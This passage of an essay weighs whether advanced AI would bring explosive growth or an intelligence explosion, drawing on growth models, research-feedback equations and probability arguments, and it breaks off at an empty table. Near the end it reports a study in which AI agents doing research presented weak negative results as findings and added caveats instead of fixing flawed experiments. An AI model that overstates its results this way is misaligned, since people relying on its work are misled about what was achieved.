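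Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth in 2018. In their model, AI that automates both production and research can cause explosive growth. But if some essential tasks are hard to automate, they take up a growing share of spending, and growth can stay modest even when machines do almost everything else. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's day, so concerts become more expensive relative to other goods.

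### Weak links in the American economy

Charles Jones has since tried to measure how tight these bottlenecks are. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as weak links in a chain, so that unlimited output of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If AI made a set of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

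(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here x is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the last column of the table above. Jones and Tonetti think tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, and use σ = 0.3.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2 per cent at most if σ is no higher than 1/2. By one estimate, the work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP, and infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by about 18 per cent. That is less than a decade of ordinary growth, and it is a serious problem for the second premise, because this is roughly the work that advanced AI would do.

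The calculation leaves out two things. The first is that some of the people who used to do that work would find other jobs. If they could all move to the other two-thirds of the economy and be as productive as the workers and machines already there, the gain would be nearly 80 per cent instead of 18. This omission also explains much of the apparent conflict with Erdil and Besiroglu, who assume that workers do move when they estimate a hundredfold jump. Without that assumption, their estimate would be tenfold. In practice, some accountants would retrain as electricians or nurses and many would not, so the true effect would lie between these extremes.

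More importantly, the 18 per cent figure omits the effect that science and engineering, which are also intellectual work, would have on physical work. It is calculated as if builders, farmers and factories would go on as before, even with an unlimited supply of engineers to design better tools for them. The Industrial Revolution consisted largely of inventions that changed physical work. Advanced AI could presumably design better robots, though companies would still need time to build and test them, however fast the design work went.

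Jones and Tonetti simulate such feedback, with automation producing ideas and ideas producing more automation. They run the simulation with two speeds of improvement in machines.

| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth | About 2 per cent a year | 4.2 per cent a year |
| Later growth | 2.5 per cent in 2075 | Over 6 per cent in 2030, nearly 10 per cent in 2040 |
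| Long-run outcome | Depends on whether people can automate the last tasks | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the slower case, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be on the present trend. In the faster case, they become infinite, which means the model no longer applies. Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion "notably slow". But growth of nearly 10 per cent a year is extremely fast by the standard of the Industrial Revolution, and the faster case clearly meets the threshold for large change.

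Their figures are more precise than their inputs justify. They asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that across American business, machines have improved faster than workers by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If the true amount of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

The value of σ is also in dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu take theirs from studies of how easily companies substitute machines for workers, which gave values between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti point out that these studies measure something different from the σ for tasks if companies can automate more tasks when wages rise. The measured values should then be higher than the σ for tasks, so Erdil and Besiroglu may have underestimated the bottlenecks.

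*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. But some critics accept the weak links and dispute the timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls much of a talk by Jones sensible, but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

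### AI that does most work and AI that does all of it

How much change advanced AI would bring depends heavily on whether it can do every task or only nearly all of them. Jones and Tonetti compare an economy in which 5 per cent of tasks always need people with one in which machines can do everything. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks remain, output rises a great deal, but growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which is half a per cent a year in the simulation. If none remain, people can reinvest output in machines that do all the work, and growth explodes.

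Cheap AI that does all work, including physical work, would therefore almost certainly bring large change. It would be like quickly adding billions of skilled workers, which the economy has never been able to do. Land and energy would eventually run short, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could build on almost 70 times as much land as they do now. Even if output could grow only in proportion to the land built on, it could grow by 30 per cent a year for 16 years.

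The premise is probable but less secure for AI that does nearly all intellectual work, since it depends on how quickly better designs turn into better machines, medicines and buildings. It is doubtful for AI that does half or even 80 per cent of intellectual work, because a fivefold gain in a third of the economy, though very welcome, would be well short of an Industrial Revolution.

This also affects what counts as the arrival of advanced AI. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. METR's tests suggest that AI is weakest at this kind of judgement. If AI masters judgement last, the large gains may come years after it has overtaken people at most of what they do each day.

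### Acemoglu's small number

The best-known sceptical forecast concerns AI of a much more limited kind. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated the gain over ten years by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. He started from research suggesting that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. The saving would average roughly 15 per cent of the cost:

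0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

This is a 0.7 per cent rise in productivity over the decade. He lowered the estimate to about 0.55 per cent, or 0.06 percentage points a year, because the experiments behind the 15 per cent figure had mostly measured easy tasks.

Others have used the same method and got much larger numbers.

| Forecast | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 |
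| Filippucci, Gal and Schief (OECD) | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, with Acemoglu's method | 0.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technological revolutions | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic, from records of how people use its AI | 0.7 to 1.8 |

The OECD figures come from an abstract in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), and Anthropic's come from *AI Economics* (2026). In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel changed Acemoglu's answer more than tenfold only by interpreting the research on tasks and savings differently. His estimate is the product of several uncertain fractions, so it is very sensitive to such choices.

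Yet even the highest of these forecasts, an extra 1.8 points a year, would leave output only about 20 per cent higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. All the forecasts concern AI that helps with some tasks, and none is an estimate of what advanced AI would do.

The method would not work for advanced AI, because multiplying shares by cost savings is accurate only when both are small. If AI did every task at a tenth of the cost, the multiplication would give a gain of 90 per cent, but the economy could produce ten times as much with the same resources. The method also covers only cheaper ways of doing what people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Acemoglu describes four channels through which AI could raise productivity, and automating more tasks is one of them.

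Acemoglu conceded in Fortune (2024) that AI might soon do far more than 4.6 per cent of tasks, or transform science, though he thought this unlikely. In June 2026 he still forecast about 0.55 per cent, and told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". So he appears to accept something like the second premise, but he doubts the first, or at least that it will be true soon.

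### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could transform the economy but argue that this will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label allows for large change. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting organizations to change how they work are separate steps, and there are limits to how fast each can happen. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They also expect many people to end up supervising AI, much as machine operators replaced manual workers.

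This is a persuasive account of the AI of 2025. It is compatible with large change, because the Industrial Revolution was also slow, but it counts against explosive growth. Even a tenfold increase in output over 40 years is growth of only 6 per cent a year.

One reply is that AI able to do a manager's job could help reorganize a company, whereas electric motors could not reorganize a factory. New companies could also start with AI staff and no old habits, then undercut established ones. This seems right for software and finance, but it applies less well to hospitals and courts, where the law may require a human. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that such laws would create artificial bottlenecks. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will insist on supervising AI, supervision will remain a human task, and the arithmetic of bottlenecks will apply to it.

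### What had happened by late 2026

On one question in a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that reported using AI rose steadily from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. A firm can answer yes even if it uses AI very little, so the figure is a better measure of how widely AI has spread than of how much work it does.

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, since AI is better at programming than at most jobs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and there was no matching increase in downloads. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* gives a likely reason: a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings, deal with the rest of the organization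 and wait for colleagues to review the code.

The bottleneck formula can be used to estimate roughly how large that remainder is. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by a factor of 1.3, coding was about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release. This is only an illustration, because 180 per cent was the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as faster work. But it shows that when AI does part of a job, we should expect a very large improvement in one task to produce a small one in the final product.

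Evidence on employment also points to a limited effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring in technology companies may explain some of the gap, but a gap this large deserves attention because junior staff tend to do the well-defined tasks that AI handles best.

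None of this tests the second premise very well, since the premise is about AI that does nearly all intellectual work, and no firm has such AI yet. Both sides predict modest gains from partial automation. In the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether people eventually automate every task or never manage the last few. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if people automate tasks at a constant rate, growth is slow at first and extremely fast near the end. Disappointing figures in 2026 or a boom in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about whether advanced AI would bring large change.

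It would be more informative if software releases started to catch up with coding activity, since that would mean AI was getting through the reviewing, planning and coordination that now hold developers back. Growth figures will soon provide another test, because in the faster simulation the American economy grows by more than 6 per cent a year in 2030.

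## Whether AI that improves AI would turn large change into a singularity

Even growth of 10 per cent a year would be far slower than the runaway process Good had in mind. The feasibility argument leads to an intelligence explosion only with the further premise that AI systems would keep designing better successors without the gains shrinking to nothing. Anyone who expects advanced AI should expect it to be able to design AI, since that is intellectual work. But Good's argument does not show how quickly the gains would shrink.

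### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument by induction. Suppose that people build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If it is also 10 per cent better at designing intelligent systems, it can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, which can do the same, and so on. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

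The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, steps of 10 per cent reach it in 49 generations. But the gains have to be sustained over many generations. Chalmers gives an example in which they shrink, with a 10 per cent gain leading to a 5 per cent gain, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every system in that series designs a better one, yet the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good's observation that a better machine could design a still better one is therefore compatible with little overall growth.

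Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, which some people deny it is. The argument needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities people care about that rise along with it. Without that link, AI might keep getting better at programming without changing medicine or politics much. The argument also depends on how people build AI. Making a brain emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, so engineers who reached human-level AI by emulation would need another method to go further.

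Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle in this part of the argument, but he argues against them only briefly. He expects a 10 per cent increase in ability to lead to breakthroughs that produce even larger gains. His example is Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage over an average person, he argues, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

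### How much Turing's example can support

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He objects that the proportionality thesis is a claim about a long process, and Turing's example covers only a small part of it. Turing worked at the start of computing, when nobody had made the easy discoveries. A sceptic can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall over dozens of generations.

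Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone would not help Chalmers, because Turing's machines had little or no ability to design anything, and Turing himself may have been a far better designer than average.

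These objections succeed against the example, since one case from the 1930s and 1940s can't support a claim about fifty generations of AI. But sceptics face the same difficulty. As Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whether a growth curve runs to infinity depends on the returns at every level of ability, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Falling returns today would still be evidence against an explosion.

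Thorstad adds that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that we should think an explosion very unlikely until its defenders provide some. This is reasonable for the claim he has in mind, that growth will accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim that there will be a shorter burst, in which AI researchers make ten years of ordinary progress in one year and then slow down, would need less evidence.

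### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. AI systems could remember far more of the existing literature than people can, but Thorstad thinks this would help only a little, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

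This evidence most weakens Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion. In that model, the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposes that effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I², so growth is hyperbolic, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He bases the falling recalcitrance on the assumption that computing power has kept doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteenfold.

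As problems get harder, research effort would also grow in an intelligence explosion, because every improvement in AI would add to the supply of researchers. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

### The research-feedback model

Economists have an equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work done per unit of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

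Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the equation for growth that depends on size, with an exponent of r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore explosive when λ exceeds β, even if ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1 and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 0.75, r is 0.85 and each doubling takes 11 per cent longer, so the growth rate falls towards zero.

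Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β. In Jones's equation, A grows at the rate δL^λ A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. So if the industry's past growth was steady, the condition for an explosion is that each doubling of research effort brought more than one doubling of efficiency.

The chip industry easily meets this condition on Thorstad's own figures. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes 21.5 doublings, and an eighteenfold increase in effort is 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of performance. Thorstad cites this history as a prime case of diminishing returns, but the returns were still high enough for an explosion if the chips had been doing the research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also get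 about five, for calculations per dollar. They warn that the figure would be lower if thinking increased but laboratories and equipment did not, and that it will fall as chips approach physical limits.

The figures for software are much closer to the threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, depending on the field. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and produce runaway growth even without additional chips. The agreement between these last two papers adds little evidence, because both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates. A best guess of 1.2 slightly favours an explosion, but the range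 extends from a quick fade to very rapid acceleration.

The model also leaves out most of what Good meant by an intelligence explosion. As Ord notes, A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with more or faster copies of researchers who are no more intelligent than before. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody has a comparable model of growth in intelligence.

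### Bottlenecks in AI research

Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm and can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. The same arithmetic limits the economic gains from partial automation. Improving AI also takes energy, materials and factories, and nobody could make all of these thousands of times more productive overnight.

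In AI research itself, the most likely bottlenecks are time and computing power. In a paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson consider the objections that training a system from scratch takes months and that many experiments need a lot of computing power. Even a million AI researchers would make slow progress if they had to wait for the same chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for training runs and experiments, so AI researchers could keep reducing the delays as they worked.

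That would work if experiments of a fixed size remained informative, but not if discoveries about the best systems required experiments on nearly the same scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside its final training runs, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal. It also cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing. This may be the most important unknown in the dispute, because the research-feedback model holds C constant and assumes that better software makes up for it.

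Physical limits are a weaker objection. Thorstad points out that some parts of a modern transistor are only about ten atoms across, that chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect chips to improve more slowly, and any growth in AI must end somewhere, but they don't show that it will end near the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum possible intelligence.

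### Linear performance from exponential computing

Thorstad's last objection is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance has grown only linearly. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises only linearly when computing power rises exponentially, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

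This result is partly due to the choice of scale, because the chess and Go figures are Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now one, although it also depends on a choice of scale.

The objection is more convincing as a warning about the size of the effect. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements could multiply the effective computing available for AI by about 10¹³ before reaching a limit, and that each jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has taken a thousandfold increase. The improvements would therefore produce about four such jumps. Four jumps in a year or two would be astonishing, but a far smaller change than the figure of 10¹³ suggests.

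### Three feedback loops

AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips, or building more chips. Davidson and colleagues treat these as separate feedback loops and expect AI to take over the work in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and the companies that build AI already have data on how their own staff do it.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Further room for improvement |
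|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new system | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | All the design and research behind new chips | Many months to bring new designs into factories and make enough chips | About 75%, together with software | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them, with robots | Years to build a factory | About 90%, together with the other two | 10⁵-fold, and another 10⁹ with all the Sun's energy |

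These percentages are informed judgements. They assume that AI has already taken over the work in question, and they set aside regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the chance that such an acceleration will actually happen is lower. The reasoning behind the 90 per cent is the easiest to follow. If robots can build robots and everything else a factory needs, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build new ones, and improvements in their design would speed up growth further.

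The feedback loop that depends on new factories is the most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest. It is much more likely than software alone to produce an explosion eventually, and people would have years to see it coming. An explosion in software could surprise everyone within months, but Davidson and colleagues give it about even odds.

### Solomonoff's example and the time each round takes

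In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how faster research could lead to a singularity. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI then takes over their work. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

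and at the end of the fourth year, computers are infinitely fast.

Ord shows exactly what this result depends on. He calls the time needed to go once round a feedback loop the generation time. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the improvement made in that round. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

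If only finitely many rounds of improvement fit in before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, the total on that date is finite. For the total to become infinite by then, infinitely many rounds must fit in, and the sum of their gains must grow without limit.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on add up to an infinite time, so there would be no singularity however large the improvement in each round, even if each multiplied A by 2ᴬ. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the rounds shrink only slightly faster, but their sum is finite, and a singularity is possible even with successive gains as small as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

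No real loop is likely to have a generation time arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows Solomonoff's example with a minimum time for each round.

| Years since AI took over | Speed with no minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | No meaningful value | 512 | 16 |
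| 6 | No meaningful value | 8,192 | 32 |

With a three-month minimum, computers are 32 times as fast by the end of year 4 and become 16 times faster every year after that. There is no longer a singularity, but speed still rises a thousandfold every two and a half years. With a one-year minimum, speed only doubles every year. Training a new AI system currently takes about three months, so the three-month minimum is conceivable for software. But Solomonoff's example is about chips, and a new generation takes much longer than three months to develop and manufacture.

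Ord expects a real explosion to go through phases. Progress would speed up while AI was replacing people in the loop and shortening each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a fast exponential, then level off as AI approached some limit. He stresses that this could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the world would get a decade of progress every year, though the curve would keep the same shape.

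### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether AI research is already feeding on itself. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the computing used for training both stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and distinguish it from an intelligence explosion, in which ability goes to infinity. They combine three estimates:

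- The efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into research have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort has doubled the efficiency.
- Doubling the efficiency raises the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
- Each extra point on the index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 per cent since AI coding agents appeared.

Together, these mean that doubling the efficiency of algorithms gives AI companies about 1.5 times as much effective research. That isn't enough to double efficiency again at the same pace, so without more people and chips, progress would gradually slow. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point on the index would have to raise productivity by about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the feedback is currently too weak but getting stronger.

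Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. On these figures, if a company doubled its research effort from outside the feedback loop, its algorithms would eventually be about five times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, rather than twice, because each improvement helps with the next. METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade without further outside effort.

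The result is also sensitive to the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Estimates vary widely, and the highest that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year. Using that in their formula instead of threefold lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, which is below the present 9 per cent. It is just as possible that the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each doubling of it has achieved less than the calculation assumes.

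The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and most such reports come from people inside the industry. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four, also based on what staff said. The company also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures are hard to compare, and lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, but they all suggest that use is growing.

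Even self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow. AI might become excellent at making algorithms more efficient, a task with a clear score, while improving slowly at work without one. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without economic output accelerating too. Chalmers allowed for this outcome when he asked whether other abilities would improve along with programming. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth to come in spurts. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that one free would halve the total cost, but progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other.

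Revenue could strengthen the loop, since better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their main calculation because it works more slowly, but it could make a larger loop self-sustaining even if the software loop alone is not.

### Whether AI can do the research

All these models assume that AI can do all or most of the work of AI researchers. It often can on tasks with a clear score. AI companies report that their recent systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. AI agents have also outperformed human experts at speeding up the training of small language models.

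Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that has no clear score. They obtained two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web, where the answers had not been published. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

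The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the original authors' ideas, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, many of which the human reviewers also raised later, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both runs ended with more than half the credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

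Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, had already argued that AI will change the world slowly. Kirgis and colleagues considered the usual alternative, anonymous peer review, but it also has serious problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that is accepted.

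The agents failed at the part of research that matters most to the feedback loop. If AI speeds up the engineering but people still have to choose the questions and recognize dead ends, human judgement will limit the pace. This limit may not last, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer systems on more papers. If the original authors began to accept the agents' work, that would be much better evidence of a coming explosion than another increase in lines of code.

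## How the premises combine, and where a date comes from

Even when each premise of an argument is fairly probable, the conclusion may not be, because the premises must all be true together. Michael Nielsen applied this to the singularity in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*. He asked which probabilities a reasonable person could hold, given how little anyone understood about brains and intelligence, and did not try to find the correct one.

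### Nielsen's calculation

Nielsen took three events from Vinge's essay:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
- C: this transforms the world enormously and begins what Vinge called the post-human era.

On this account C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A, so

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

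where p(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen then chose a range for each term.

| | A | B, if A happens | C, if B happens | Result for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest reasonable range | 10 to 90% | 10 to 90% | 20 to 90% | 0.2 to 73% |
| Moderate range | 20 to 80% | 20 to 80% | 30 to 80% | 1.2 to 51% |

He thought that giving A only a 1 per cent chance would require a deep insight into how human thought works, which nobody had. Giving it 99 per cent would be just as overconfident, since there might be an unknown bottleneck or a collapse of civilization. People tend to be too sure even on easy questions. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

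A range from 0.2 to 73 per cent rules out very little. It does count against calling the singularity nonsense, because even 0.2 per cent requires the most sceptical figure at every step. Nielsen chose his ranges long before today's AI systems existed. The abilities of those systems are a good reason to put A well above the sceptic's 10 or 20 per cent, but they are weaker evidence about B and C.

### Leaving out runaway self-improvement

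As one of Nielsen's readers pointed out, AI could bring large change without B. If we drop B and keep Nielsen's other figures, the widest range becomes 2 to 81 per cent and the moderate range 6 to 64 per cent. The top of each range hardly changes, but the bottom rises tenfold in the widest range and fivefold in the moderate one.

This overstates the gain a little, because Nielsen's figures for C assumed machines far more intelligent than people. AI that never improved itself would presumably have a smaller effect. It is better to count both routes to large change, L:

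p(L|A) = p(L|B) × p(B|A) + p(L|A without B) × (1 − p(B|A))

Suppose that large change is 90 per cent likely with runaway self-improvement and 50 per cent likely without it. If runaway self-improvement has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the probability that advanced AI brings large change is 70 per cent, of which 45 points come from the self-improvement route. If runaway self-improvement has only a 20 per cent chance, the total is 58 per cent, of which 18 points come from that route. Doubts about an intelligence explosion therefore only modestly weaken the conclusion that AI will transform society.

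### The multiple-stage fallacy

Other readers complained that Nielsen's answer depended on how many steps he split his argument into. One reader divided it into smaller steps, such as whether Moore's law would last long enough and whether copyright law would let an AI rewrite itself. With eight steps, each with a probability of 10 to 90 per cent, the result ranges from one in a hundred million to 43 per cent.

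Nielsen replied that the probabilities of the small steps have to multiply to the probability of the large one. His reader's lowest figures implied that somebody could design a working AI and that there was a 99 per cent chance nobody would ever run it. This is fair, but it also applies to his own ranges. If ignorance justifies 10 to 90 per cent for each of three events, it is unclear why it doesn't justify the same range for C itself. The very low end of his range for C comes partly from his choice of three steps.

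Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. In his explanation, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, people judge each stage by what they believe now, when they should imagine that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They also overlook other routes to the same result and avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Trump won, and each stage he survived was a reason to expect him to survive the next.

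A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that machine intelligence is easy, in which case A, B and C each have a 90 per cent chance of following from the step before. Otherwise it is hard, and each has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who treats the steps as independent gives each one 50 per cent and gets 12.5 per cent for all three. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5 per cent

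because success at A would make it much more likely that we live in the easy world. Nielsen's formula allows for this, since its terms are conditional, but people who fill in the numbers often don't.

Kaufman still defends the method. He had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, and says he made each figure conditional on the earlier ones. Listing the steps makes people think about each one, and businesses use the same method to predict how many prospects will become customers. But businesses can check their estimates against thousands of customers, while nobody has seen a transition to advanced AI.

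### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

The most detailed use of the method on AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It estimates the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. In the last column below, we halve the chance of failure at every step.

| Step, if the earlier ones succeed | Their estimate | With half the chance of failure |
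|---|---|---|
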